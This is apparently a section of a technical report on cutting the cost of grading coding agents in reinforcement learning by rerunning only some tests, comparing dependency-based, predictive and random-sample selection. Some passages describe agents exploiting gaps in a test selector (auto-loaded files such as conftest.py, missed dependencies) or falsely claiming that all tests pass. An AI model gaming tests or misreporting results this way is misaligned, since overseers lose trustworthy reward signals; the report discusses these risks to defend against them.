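STARTS, another Java tool, records dependencies without running any tests. It reads the compiled classes, finds which other classes each one mentions, and follows these links from each test class to everything the test could reach. If any of those classes has changed, it selects the test. *An Extensive Study of Static Regression Test Selection in Modern Software Evolution* examines this approach, which is called static because it analyzes code without executing it. Ekstazi's approach is dynamic. According to *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites*, static analysis can be faster and is easy to do in advance, but dynamic analysis is usually safer and more precise.

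Static analysis can miss a dependency that exists only while the program runs. Suppose a reporting program reads the class name CsvExporter from a configuration file and asks Java to load the class with that name, a technique called reflection. A test that exports a report uses CsvExporter, but static analysis finds no link between them because the name appears nowhere in the program's other code. If an agent breaks CsvExporter, STARTS would skip the test. Ekstazi would select it because the earlier run loaded that class. If the agent instead changes the name in the configuration file, Ekstazi still selects the test because the file's checksum differs, even though no code has changed.

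*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) shows the same gap in OPAL, a static analyzer for Java, which misses a call when a variable holds the class name. In an earlier benchmark, OPAL handled only 6 of 16 reflection cases. Reflection was also the only reason Shi and colleagues found for static selection missing tests in the projects they had studied earlier. In *Reflection-Aware Static Regression Test Selection* (2019), Shi, Hadzi-Tanovic and colleagues tried five remedies. One that combined static and dynamic analysis took 75.8% as long as a full rerun, and could still miss tests when some tests depended on run order.

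Build-graph selection uses dependency records that developers have already written. In a large codebase, each project declares which other projects it needs, so that a build system can compile them in the right order. When a project changes, the testing system runs all the tests in that project and every project that depends on it. In Gligoric's example from TAP, Google's testing system, a change to Guava, a general-purpose library, triggers all the Guava and YouTube tests, while a change to YouTube triggers all the YouTube tests but none of Guava's. Shi, Zhao and Marinov (2019) note that companies adopted this coarse, project-level selection while researchers were proposing class-level selection.

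Build-graph selection needs almost no analysis, but engineers at Facebook objected that it selects far too many tests when a widely shared library changes. A more basic drawback for training on tasks like those in SWE-bench is that each task involves one project, and the method skips no tests inside a changed project, so every patch would trigger a full rerun.

### What the Java tools saved and missed

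Gligoric evaluated Ekstazi on 615 revisions of 32 open-source projects with nearly 5 million lines of code. He timed the whole build command, including startup, because that is how long a developer waits. In the table, times are percentages of the time for a full rerun, and long suites are those that take more than a minute.

| Projects | Tests selected | Time with recording | Time without recording |
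|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 14% | 68% | 53% |
| 16 with short suites | 14% | 90% | 72% |
| 16 with long suites | 15% | 46% | 34% |
| Camel, 22-minute suite | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| Hadoop, 24-minute suite | 7% | 38% | 22% |
| Commons Math, 4-minute suite | 6% | 77% | 16% |

The share of time saved is much smaller than the share of tests skipped, and for some short suites Ekstazi took longer than a full rerun. Camel and Hadoop are the most relevant to the running example because their suites take about as long as its 20-minute suite. With recording, the example would take 1.8 minutes at Camel's rate but 7.6 minutes at Hadoop's.

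These timings don't show how many failures selection misses. Shin, Ghosh and Vijayasarathy's *An empirical comparison of four Java-based regression test selection techniques* tested Ekstazi, STARTS, HyRTS and the code coverage tool OpenClover on multiple revisions of five projects. It used HyRTS's choices as the standard for which tests each tool should select. HyRTS analyzes individual methods in changed files and whole files elsewhere.

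OpenClover selected the most tests but was significantly worse than Ekstazi and STARTS at including the ones it should have selected. Ekstazi and STARTS didn't differ on missed tests, but STARTS ran more unnecessary ones. Averaged across all four tools, the selected tests detected 8.75% fewer faults than the full suites. If the same loss applied to agents' patches, roughly 9 of every 100 broken patches that a full rerun catches would become accepted failures. A trainer using the best of the four tools might lose less.

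Test selection based on file or class dependencies can also be made more precise without tracking individual methods. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *More Precise Regression Test Selection via Reasoning about Semantics-Modifying Changes*, modified Ekstazi and STARTS to ignore edits that don't change a program's behavior. On 1,150 versions of 23 projects, the modified tools selected 41.7% fewer tests than the original Ekstazi and 31.8% fewer than the original STARTS, with no loss in safety.

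### Why file records save little in Python

Python projects behave differently because importing one module can run code from many others. When a test imports a module, Python also runs the `__init__.py` file of every package that contains it, and those files often import much of the project. In the ten projects that Wang and colleagues studied, the average test file imported 83% of all source files, so an edit to any of those files would cause the test to be selected.

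To measure the effect, NameRTS's developers built EkstaP, a Python version of Ekstazi's method, and compared it with BabelRTS and NameRTS. The last column applies each tool's average saving to the example's 20-minute suite.

| Tool | Test files skipped | Time saved | Commits with no affected test file missed | Minutes in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EkstaP | 7.4% | 3.1% | 100% | 19.4 |
| BabelRTS | 28.4% | 22.0% | 76.6% | 15.6 |
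| NameRTS | 69.9% | 45.6% | 99.6% | 10.9 |

A perfect tool would have skipped 80.7% of the test files. EkstaP missed no affected test files, but it couldn't skip any test files in three of the projects. BabelRTS reads imports from the source code and misses some implicit and run-time imports. It missed affected test files in 52% of commits in pylint, a code checker that loads many plugins while it runs.

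NameRTS keeps a finer record, collecting the names of the functions, classes and shared variables that each test file uses. It looks up every definition of those names in the project, adds the names used in those definitions, and repeats until it finds no new ones. It selects the test file if the result includes anything the patch changed. A common method name could link a test to dozens of unrelated classes, so for the 500 names that expand the search most, NameRTS follows a function only if the recorded run shows that the test file called it. It makes exceptions for cases such as newly added functions, which no earlier run could have called.

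Seven of the ten projects also appear in SWE-bench, so these results are a reasonable guide to what a trainer could expect, though they vary a lot between projects. NameRTS saved 67% of the testing time in scikit-learn but only 10% in the documentation tool Sphinx, where tests run quickly and the overhead is larger relative to testing time. In matplotlib, a plotting library, 5 of the 50 commits changed a function that runs during import, and NameRTS selected every test for those commits.

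Tracking individual tests instead of test files could save more time. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* traced which tests run the functions that contain the bug in each SWE-bench Verified task. On average, 528 of 11,769 tests (4.5%) ran them. In the running example, that would be 90 tests, which take 54 seconds. But this estimate covers only the functions at fault, while an agent may edit others, and it leaves out the time to record coverage for the whole suite.

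### Giving the agent a map of the tests

A dependency record can also help an agent check its own patch before submitting it. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a tool that parses a Python repository and links tests to code through calls, imports and file names. For example, it links a test file called test_parser.py to parser.py. It then scores each test that a change might affect:

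$$\text{score} = 0.7\,w + 0.3\,c ,$$

where $w$ is a weight for the type of link and $c$ is the confidence in it. With the default settings, the scores are as follows.

| Link between the test and the changed code | $w$ | $c$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Depends on the file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Reaches it through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
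| Imports the file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

TDAD keeps the highest score for each test and selects at most 50 tests by default. The agent gets a text file that maps source files to tests, along with 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures. This selection isn't safe, because the links come from static analysis and naming conventions, and because the limit can exclude affected tests. If 400 tests depend on an edited function, at least 350 of them are left out.

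Alonso and colleagues tried the tool on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that runs on a personal computer. They counted regressions, meaning pass-to-pass tests that failed after the patch.

| Agent | Regressions | Patches with at least one regression | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 562 of 9,245 tests (6.08%) | 30.2% | 31% |
| Told to write tests first | 799 of 8,040 tests (9.94%) | 33.3% | 31% |
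| Told to write tests first, with TDAD's map | 155 of 8,536 tests (1.82%) | 33.3% | 29% |

Regressions fell by 407, from 562 without the map to 155 with it, and two tasks account for 390 of that drop. In one, the agent broke 322 tests without the map and 12 with it. In the other, it broke 80 tests without the map and submitted no patch with it. The share of patches with at least one regression didn't fall, and a binary reward depends on that share. The map may prevent patches that break many tests, but this experiment gives little reason to think it produces more patches that break nothing.

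A second trial used another small model and 25 tasks. The agent solved 8 tasks with the map and 6 without it, and caused no regressions in either case. Neither trial used a frontier model or included a significance test.

There is better evidence that relevant tests help agents solve tasks. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* gave two agents a tool that runs about nine regression tests, chosen using the issue description and coverage data. One agent used Claude Sonnet 4 on 300 tasks, and the other used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 500. With the tool, they solved 8.0% to 9.4% more issues in relative terms, and the average cost per task fell by 8% to 23%.

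Without such help, agents often run the wrong tests. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, examined five repair agents on SWE-bench Verified. They counted a regression test as relevant if its file contained any of the task's official pass-to-pass tests. The three agents that follow a fixed sequence of steps all ran regression tests on more than 85% of tasks. AutoCodeRover ran relevant tests in 100% of cases, but only because it runs the whole suite by default. Agentless ran them in 45% of cases and MASAI in 4%.

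These agents used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current agents may choose tests better. People also find the task difficult. In the development logs Gligoric studied, programmers who picked tests by hand left out affected tests 74% of the time. A trainer therefore shouldn't take an agent's choice of tests as evidence that the skipped tests pass.

### One record for many rollouts

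Test impact analysis suits reinforcement learning better than ordinary development because every rollout of a task can use the same dependency record from the baseline run. In ordinary development, a tool has to update its record after every commit.

Let $T$ be the time of a full rerun, $aT$ the time of the baseline run with recording, and $fT$ the average time to choose and run the selected tests for one rollout. Over $n$ rollouts, selection takes $aT + nfT$ and full reruns take $nT$, so the record saves time when

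$$n > \frac{a}{1-f} .$$

Wang and colleagues' measurements give $a$ as about 1.19 and $f$ as about 0.52 for NameRTS, so using the record saves time overall from the third rollout. With the example's suite and a group of eight rollouts, testing would take an average of 13.4 minutes per rollout instead of 20. If the task came up ten times in training, for 80 rollouts in all, the average would fall to 10.7 minutes. These figures assume that agents' patches affect about as many tests as developers' commits do.

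The trainer can save a little more time by turning off recording while it grades rollouts, since the next rollout starts from the baseline again. On long suites, Ekstazi takes 46% of the time of a full rerun with recording on and 34% with it off. Turning it off matters most for projects like Commons Math, where recording is slow. The first recorded run took about eight times as long as usual, but later runs without recording took 16% of the full time. Recording would save time overall from the tenth rollout, so one group of eight wouldn't be enough.

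As in safe selection, an old record can remain valid even when a patch creates new dependencies. Suppose an agent edits a price function so that it calls a currency converter for the first time. The record doesn't link the price tests to the converter. But those tests can reach the converter only through the edited function, so the trainer selects them anyway.

This works only if the trainer compares the agent's final code with the baseline. Suppose the trainer checks the price edit, finds that all tests pass, and later checks only newer changes. If the agent then breaks the converter, the trainer skips the price tests because the old record doesn't connect them to the converter. Gligoric likewise notes that a tool doesn't have to collect dependencies every time, as long as it compares the new code with the version it recorded.

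Some patches change a test's behavior without changing anything in its dependency record. A program may load every file in a plugin folder, so a new file there can affect existing tests. Similarly, Python's pytest framework loads any file named conftest.py in a test folder, and that file can change how every test there runs. The records can also miss dependencies that pass through outside libraries. NameRTS missed a test in Sphinx because a library it didn't analyze called one of Sphinx's functions. Agents could learn to exploit such gaps during training. A trainer can close some of them by recording the contents of folders that the program scans, and by rerunning every test whenever a patch adds a file that the program or test framework loads automatically.

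## Predictive selection: choosing tests by their chance of failing

A dependency record shows which tests a change could affect, but most of those tests pass. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost 99.9% of the tests linked to a change by Facebook's build records passed. Predictive selection uses a model trained on past changes and test results to pick the tests most likely to fail. Facebook's blog post *Predictive test selection* describes this as estimating how likely a given test is to find a regression in a change, rather than asking which tests the change could affect.

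Predictive selection lets a trainer skip tests that run changed code, which safe selection never allows. The trainer can therefore no longer assume that the change can't affect the skipped tests. If the selected tests pass, the claim "all tests pass" is only probably true, and the probability depends on how often the predictive model misses failures.

### How Facebook's system picks tests

Facebook's developers submitted tens of thousands of changes a week to the company's mobile code, and each change could affect around ten thousand tests. A "test" here is a group of test cases that the build system runs together, and the group fails if any case in it fails.

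Each training example pairs a past change with a test that depends on it and records whether the test failed. The examples cover three months. Machalica and colleagues train the model on the older ones and evaluate it on the most recent week, because in use it always predicts results for changes newer than its training data.

Running only the selected tests would never reveal the failures that the selection missed. Facebook therefore runs every dependent test on a sample of nearly a quarter of all changes, in hours when its machines are less busy. It trains the model on these results, using the following features.

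| What the feature describes | Features in the final model |
|---|---|
| The change | Types of the edited files; number of recent changes to those files |
| The test | Failure rates over the last 7, 14, 28 and 56 days; project name; number of test cases |
| The link between them | Fewest dependency steps from an edited file to the test |

The team dropped four other features that made predictions worse on at least one measure. One counted the words that a test's path shares with the paths of the edited files, even though developers often name tests after the code they check.

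The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It gives every dependent test a score from 0 to 1. The system runs all tests that score above a threshold, and always runs at least a fixed number of the highest-scoring tests. A risky change can trigger far more tests than this minimum. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the minimum is three. If five tests score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the system runs the first four. If they score 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it still runs the first three.

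### Test recall and change recall

Test recall is the share of all failing tests that the system selects. Change recall is the share of faulty changes for which it selects at least one failing test. For a set of changes $D$, let $F_d$ be the tests that would fail on change $d$ and $S_d$ the tests selected for it. Then

$$\text{test recall} = \frac{\sum_{d \in D} |S_d \cap F_d|}{\sum_{d \in D} |F_d|}, \qquad \text{change recall} = \frac{|\{d \in D : S_d \cap F_d \neq \emptyset\}|}{|\{d \in D : F_d \neq \emptyset\}|}.$$

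The two can differ a lot because one change may break many tests. The table shows 1,000 invented faulty changes.

| Faulty changes | Failing tests in each | Selected in each | Failures caught | Changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 19 | 9,500 of 10,000 | 500 |
| 499 | 1 | 1 | 499 of 499 | 499 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| **1,000** | | | **9,999 of 10,500 (95.2%)** | **999 (99.9%)** |

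The system misses 501 failures, but 500 of them are in changes that it catches through another test, so they don't affect a binary reward. The other failure is in a change that the system wrongly accepts. A trainer with a binary reward should therefore look at change recall, while one that gives partial credit for each passing test also needs test recall.

Facebook sets the threshold to reach its target test recall and the fixed number to reach its target change recall. Running the two highest-scoring tests catches a failure in 70% of faulty changes, but reaching 99.9% takes about 230 tests. In production, the combined system caught over 95% of individual failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes while running less than a third of the dependent tests. It halved the number of machines needed for testing. In the running example, where build records would link every change to all 2,000 tests,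 running a third of the suite takes 6.7 minutes.

### Keeping flaky failures out of the data

In Facebook's full runs, about four times as many tests failed intermittently as failed consistently. A model trained on the raw results could learn mainly which tests are flaky. Machalica and colleagues therefore rerun each failed test until it passes, up to ten attempts in all, and count it as a failure only if every attempt fails. They do this for both training and evaluation data.

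To see how much this matters, they trained a second model with flaky failures counted as real. When it selected 15% of the dependent tests, it appeared to catch about 90% of failures but caught only about 70% of the consistent ones. If they had deployed it, they would have missed three times as many real failures as they expected.

The retries also hide some real bugs. Suppose an agent introduces a timing error that makes a test fail half the time. The chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 1,024, so the system would almost always classify the failure as flaky. Facebook's recall figures therefore leave out most intermittent bugs.

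### Later systems and language models

*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that selects tests for a mobile app at T-Technologies without dependency records. It learns from which files changed and how close they are to each test in the folder structure. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) uses a model much like Facebook's. At ByteDance, Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (*FastCI*, 2026) gave a GPT-5.5 agent each change and a list of tests, and asked which tests the change affected.

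| System | Tests run | What it caught | Effect on time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Technologies, larger selection | 15% | 95% of failures | 36 minutes instead of 202 |
| T-Technologies, up to 50 tests | 0.8% | 26% of failures | 7 minutes instead of 202 |
| Google | 25% | 85% of breaking changes | Median time to detection falls from 107 to 37 minutes |
| ByteDance, GPT-5.5 agent | 39.4% | 54.6% of affected tests | GPU cost falls by 58% |

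The T-Technologies result with 15% of tests is the strongest of these. With 50 tests, the system did much worse in production than in trials on past data, where it caught an average of 47% of failures per change. Part of the drop may come from a filter, added in production, that removes tests outside the changed modules. Google's model caught 85% of breaking changes, considerably more than the 56% caught by a random quarter of the tests, but it still missed about one in seven.

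The language model did only moderately better than chance, since a random selection of the same size would include 39.4% of the affected tests on average. Using a record of the functions each test had run before, selection included 84.5% of the affected tests while choosing slightly fewer tests overall. Qiao and colleagues attribute the gap to the agent's difficulty working out complete execution paths in a large codebase. Their measure counts every test that runs changed code, whether or not it fails, so the agent's recall of failing tests could be higher or lower. Newer models may do better.

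Plyusnin and colleagues had more success using a language model to turn the code of tests and changed files into numerical features. On past data, this raised the average share of failures among the top 50 tests from 47% to 82%. Selection took seven minutes instead of 22 seconds on a 16-core machine without a GPU, which was too slow for the company. In the running example, seven minutes is a third of the time a full rerun would take. A version that used only the code, with no record of past failures, did about as well as the original system. That could help with training tasks, which often have no history of test results.

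### Why recall may fall on agents' patches

Facebook's 99.9% is an average over the faulty changes in a sample of one week's work. Machalica and colleagues call it a guarantee, but they acknowledge that a week of results can't ensure the same performance for much longer. The model could also usually miss a certain kind of faulty change with little effect on the average, as long as developers rarely make that kind of change.

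Suppose a selector catches every faulty change that breaks many tests but only 90% of those that break a single test. If 1% of developers' faulty changes break a single test, the selector's change recall is 99.9%. If half of an agent's faulty patches do, its change recall falls to 95%, and it accepts 5% of faulty patches instead of 0.1%.

Some evidence suggests that changes that break few tests are harder to catch. Google's model had higher recall for changes that broke at least ten tests than for breaking changes in general, though Kondareddy and colleagues caution that their labels are less reliable when few tests break. Google's system also looks for failures that were missed by testing before the code was submitted, which may partly explain why its change recall is lower than Facebook's. Similarly, a coding agent that runs some tests and fixes the failures it finds will tend to submit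 patches whose remaining failures are harder to find.

Agents' changes also differ from people's in ways that a selector's features would capture. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared commits in 1,226 repositories and found a median of 60 changed lines for Claude Code, 26 for GitHub Copilot and 21 for people in the same period. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, 2026) studied changes that break compatibility with existing code. Agents made fewer of these than people overall, at a rate of 3.45%, but their rate was 6.72% when they reorganized code and 9.35% for routine maintenance. A selector that learned from people's changes which kinds are risky could therefore misjudge an agent's patches.

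The test's failure history may also be missing. When agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* broke a passing test, the test usually belonged to a feature they had built earlier in the same series of requests. Such a test is too new to have a useful failure rate, which was among the most valuable inputs to Facebook's model.

None of these studies measured a selector's recall on an agent during reinforcement learning, where the patches change as the model learns. As the agent stops making obvious mistakes, a growing share of its remaining failures may be narrow. Also, if the selector tends to miss a certain kind of failure, patches with that failure receive a reward of 1, and training makes them more common. This can happen even if the agent never learns how the selector works, and it would be worse if the agent deliberately evaded the selector.

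Suppose 150 of the example's 512 rollouts break at least one regression test, close to the share that Alonso and colleagues found for a small model. With a change recall of 99.9%, the trainer would accept a faulty patch about once every seven steps. With Google's recall of 85%, it would accept 22 or 23 faulty patches per step, or about 6% of the patches that appear to pass.

Facebook can tolerate missing some failures because it runs all tests every few hours and reports any failure to developers. In training, if a missed failure is discovered hours later, the model has usually already been updated with the wrong reward.

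### Retraining the selector and what it costs

The usual remedy is to retrain the selector on recent full reruns. Facebook does this every week and replaces the old model only if the new one meets set standards. Google got better results with three weeks of training data than with shorter or longer periods.

How quickly a selector goes out of date varies widely. Plyusnin and colleagues found that they could wait up to six months to retrain without much loss, except when developers were adding new modules. In *Scalable and Accurate Test Case Prioritization in Continuous Integration Contexts* (2021), Yaraghi, Bagherzadeh and colleagues studied 25 open-source Java projects and recommend retraining at least every 11 builds (a build is one round of compiling and testing). The shorter interval is probably the better guide, because a model in training may change its behavior faster than a team of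 developers does.

In the running example, a trainer that copied Facebook's proportions would rerun the full suite for a quarter of the rollouts, or 128, which takes 2,560 minutes. Running a third of the suite for the other 384 takes another 2,560 minutes. The total is half the original 10,240 minutes, before counting retries and the time to train and run the selector. Without the full reruns for retraining, the total would be a third of the original. Facebook does its full runs in off-peak hours, but there are no off-peak hours in a training run that continues around the clock.

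These full reruns may still be too few to show that the selector works. With 150 faulty patches per step, a quarter of the rollouts would include 37 or 38 of them. To show with 95% confidence that the selector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, the trainer would need about 3,000 faulty patches with no misses, which takes 80 steps. By then the model has changed 80 times, and the early results may no longer apply. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% takes only 59 faulty patches with no misses, or two steps. A trainer can quickly detect a large drop in recall, but can't confirm that a figure like Facebook's still holds.

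There may also be little training data for each repository. Facebook's model was trained on one constantly changing repository, whereas an agent's training set can include hundreds of repositories with only a few rollouts for each task. A selector shared across repositories could learn general patterns, such as the effect of distance between a test and an edited file, but much less about which tests in a particular project tend to fail.

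The trainer can also save time by running the tests predicted most likely to fail first, stopping at the first failure, and finishing the suite if nothing fails. Qiao and colleagues note that other systems often use predictions to order tests because predictions give no clear guarantee that a test is safe to skip. In their own system, ordering tests by past failures cut the median GPU time before the first failure by 89.2%.

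If this method found a failure within a minute in each of the example's 150 faulty rollouts, testing would take 7,390 minutes per step, 28% less than running every suite to the end. A poor prediction would delay the first failure but couldn't cause a failure to be accepted. The saving shrinks as the agent improves and fewer rollouts fail.

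## Random sampling: how many tests catch a false claim

The simplest partial rerun is a random sample. The trainer picks some of the tests at random, each with the same chance, and runs them on the agent's final code. This needs no dependency record, failure history or trained selector, so choosing the tests takes almost no work. If the trainer picks a new sample for each rollout and the agent can't learn the sample in advance, the chance of catching a false claim has an exact formula that depends only on how many tests the suite has, how many fail and how many the trainer runs.

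### The chance of missing every failure

Suppose a suite has $N$ tests, $f$ of them fail on the agent's code, and the trainer runs $k$ tests at random. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ possible sets of $k$ tests, all equally likely. A draw misses every failure if all $k$ tests come from the $N-f$ that pass, and there are $\binom{N-f}{k}$ such sets. The chance of a miss is therefore

$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{\binom{N-f}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} = \prod_{i=0}^{f-1} \frac{N-k-i}{N-i} .$$

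For example, five tests make 10 possible pairs. If two of the five tests fail, only 3 pairs contain no failure, so a random sample of two misses both failures 30% of the time. The product on the right gives the same answer by taking the failing tests one at a time and multiplying the chances that each is left out of the sample. When $f$ is small compared with $N$, the product is close to $(1 - k/N)^f$.

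In the running example, a random sample of 100 of the 2,000 tests takes one minute to run. If a single test fails, the sample includes it 5% of the time. If 20 tests fail, the sample includes at least one of them about 64% of the time.

| Failing tests | 100 run (1 min) | 200 run (2 min) | 500 run (5 min) | 1,000 run (10 min) | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 1,900 |
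| 2 | 10% | 19% | 44% | 75% | 1,553 |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 76% | 97% | 901 |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99.7% | over 99.99% | 277 |
| 100 | 99.5% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 58 |

Random sampling is good at catching a grossly false claim but poor at catching a single regression. A one-minute check will almost always catch an agent that reports "all tests pass" when 100 tests fail. If only one test fails, the chance of catching it equals the share of the suite that the trainer runs, so running half the suite gives a 50% chance. A heavy penalty for false claims can partly make up for a low catch rate.

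### How many tests a broken patch fails

How well sampling catches a faulty patch depends on how many tests the patch breaks, which varies widely. In the experiment by Alonso and colleagues, the two worst patches from the agent with no extra instructions broke every regression test for their tasks, so rerunning any one test would have exposed either patch. The agent's other 24 faulty patches broke 160 tests in total, an average of 6.7 each. One of them broke only 4 of 352 tests, and a random 5% sample would miss all four about 81% of the time.

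In a mature project, a regression can break even fewer tests. Haben, Habchi and colleagues examined 10,000 consecutive test runs of the Chromium web browser, which has about 200,000 tests (*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, 2023). In 2,415 of these runs, at least one test failed and kept failing when repeated. Those runs averaged 2.7 such tests each, although one had 579. With that average, a random 5% sample of the tests would catch at most 13% of the failing runs, and probably fewer, because a few runs with many failing tests raise the average.

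Many bugs also have only one test that targets them. *Understanding Bug-Reproducing Tests* (2026) found that 80% of the tests written to reproduce known bugs were the only such test for their bug. This makes a single failure a realistic case, though it doesn't prove that 80% of regressions would break only one test, because other tests might also fail if the bug came back. Regressions are common in agents' work, too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, they were the most common kind of first failure for every model, at 37% to 55%.

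### Random samples against minimization and safe selection

Random sampling looked better in early experiments than it does in these figures. *An Empirical Study of Regression Test Selection Techniques*, by Graves, Harrold and colleagues, compared it with minimization (the fewest tests that cover the change) and with Rothermel and Harrold's safe algorithm. They tried each method on 200 test suites for each of many faulty versions of nine C programs. They counted a method as effective on a suite unless it left out every test that would have revealed the fault.

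| Method | Tests run | Median effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimization | Usually 1, never more than 12 | 16% |
| Random quarter of the suite | 25% | 88% |
| Safe selection | 60% (median) | 100% |

A random sample with fewer than five extra tests did as well as minimization on average, so minimization was worthwhile only if its analysis took less time than running the extra tests.

Safe selection had a clearer advantage, but random samples of the same average size came close. In half the program versions, they were at least 96.7% as effective as safe selection when the suites had been built to cover all the code, and at least 89% as effective when the suites were themselves random. Safe selection again did best on the largest programs.

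Random sampling did well here because many of the faults broke several tests. By the miss formula, a random quarter of a suite catches 88% of faults that break about seven tests, but only 25% of faults that break one. The people who planted the faults in the seven smallest programs had also discarded any fault that fewer than three tests, from a pool of thousands, could detect. The researchers' definition also counted a suite with no test that could reveal the fault as no loss, which makes every method look better. A trainer should therefore not expect a random quarter to catch 88% when agents have already fixed the obvious failures.

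### Detecting a failure and estimating a pass rate

Random sampling is much better at estimating what share of the suite passes. If $x$ of the $k$ sampled tests pass, the estimate is $\hat{p} = x/k$. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible draws equals the true pass rate $p$. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{k} \cdot \frac{N-k}{N-1} .$$

The second factor falls to zero as the sample grows to include the whole suite. If 20 of the example's 2,000 tests fail, the true pass rate is 99%, and the pass rate in a sample of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.97 percentage points. If one test fails, the true rate is 99.95% and the standard deviation is 0.22 points.

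A precise estimate of the pass rate may still not show whether all tests pass. If one of the 2,000 tests fails, 95% of 100-test samples miss it and give an estimate of 100%. That estimate is only 0.05 percentage points too high, but the claim "all tests pass" is false and the correct binary reward is zero. When all 100 sampled tests pass, the trainer can be 95% confident that at most 57 tests in the full set fail. That rules out a disastrous patch, but a patch with 57 failures is still far from correct.

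High pass rates can also hide a failure to do the task. On bug fixes in *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several repositories, an agent using a Gemini model passed 99.77% of the regression tests but only 31% of the fail-to-pass tests. An agent using a GPT model passed 99.89% and 75%, respectively. A sample dominated by regression tests would barely distinguish the two agents. This is another reason to run the fail-to-pass tests every time and sample only from the regression tests.

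Since a sample estimates the pass rate so well, it may seem sensible to use the pass rate as the reward. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, tried this with full test results on a model of 30 billion parameters, and its performance soon collapsed. Training with the binary reward instead raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 26.0% to 34.6%. They give three reasons why pass rates mislead:

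- Many tests may check the same function, so that function counts many times over.
- Most tests are regression tests that already passed, so breaking a few of them can cost more reward than fixing the bug earns.
- Easy tests outnumber hard ones, so a patch can score well while failing everything difficult.

The paper's own method groups tests that fail on the same patches and gives more weight to groups that fewer patches pass. This raised the score to 38.3%. But the method compares results from the same tests across all of a task's rollouts, so a trainer couldn't use it if each rollout had its own random sample of tests.

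### Sampling tasks to estimate an agent's score

The same distinction matters when developers evaluate a finished agent. They usually want its average score on a benchmark, which they can estimate cheaply by running only some of the tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 ways of choosing those tasks without first running the agent, using ten benchmarks. The table shows three of them on SWE-bench Verified, each choosing 100 of the 500 tasks. The figures are medians over 13 agents. Running all 500 tasks costs about $225 per agent.

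| How the tasks are chosen | Error in estimated score | Failures found | Cost of running them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 points | 27.4 | $45 |
| In turn from categories such as repository and text length | 1.8 points | 29.0 | $47 |
| Hardest first, as rated by a language model on several factors | 25.8 points | 53.0 | $80 |

The variance formula predicts an average error of about 3.2 points for the random sample, close to the measured 3.3. Choosing the hardest tasks finds almost twice as many failures, but it makes the agent look much worse than it is. Finding one failing test among 2,000 is much harder than finding some failures in this setting, where agents typically fail about 27% of the tasks and any sample of 100 will contain plenty.

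For developers who only want to know which of several agents is better, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish the agents. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and preserved rankings well. The method is less suitable for estimating scores. When Asgari and colleagues adapted it to do that, the error on SWE-bench Verified was 12.6 points. It would also be a bad way to choose regression tests in training, because it would remove the tests that almost every patch passes, and a rare regression may break only one of those.

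A small random sample of tasks can give a misleading result by chance. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often different versions of an agent would solve tasks in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*. In one of their settings, the worst of 500 random draws of 25 tasks from sets of 250 gave an estimate that was off by as much as 32 percentage points.

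Stratified sampling, which divides the tasks into groups and draws from each in proportion to its size, gave better results. Grouping tasks by how often earlier versions had solved them reduced the typical error by 31% to 51% across the settings tested, and the error in the worst draw from 32 points to 23. Grouping by repository made little difference, so the groups have to be related to the outcome.

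Ayyad and colleagues then replaced the random draw within each group with the tasks on which the agent had behaved most typically. This reduced the average error by another 3% to 11%. A 10% subset kept the median error below 5% and used 345 million tokens instead of 3.44 billion. Typical tasks help estimate an average, but a trainer looking for an unusual regression would have little reason to prefer typical tests.

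### Getting more from each draw

Stopping at the first failure also shortens a random sample. If 20 of the example's tests fail, a sample of up to 100 takes 63 tests on average, or 38 seconds, and still catches the patch 64% of the time. If only one test fails, stopping early saves almost nothing. Stopping early also makes the simple estimate of the pass rate unreliable. The estimate is 0% if the first test fails, for example, so a trainer that needs the pass rate has to finish the sample.

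Running the whole suite until something fails also saves time when the order is random. On average, the first failure comes at position

$$\frac{N+1}{f+1} .$$

This is about the 95th test if 20 tests fail and the 1,000th if one does. If each of the example's 150 faulty rollouts broke one test, testing would take 8,740 minutes per step instead of 10,240, a 15% reduction that requires no prediction.

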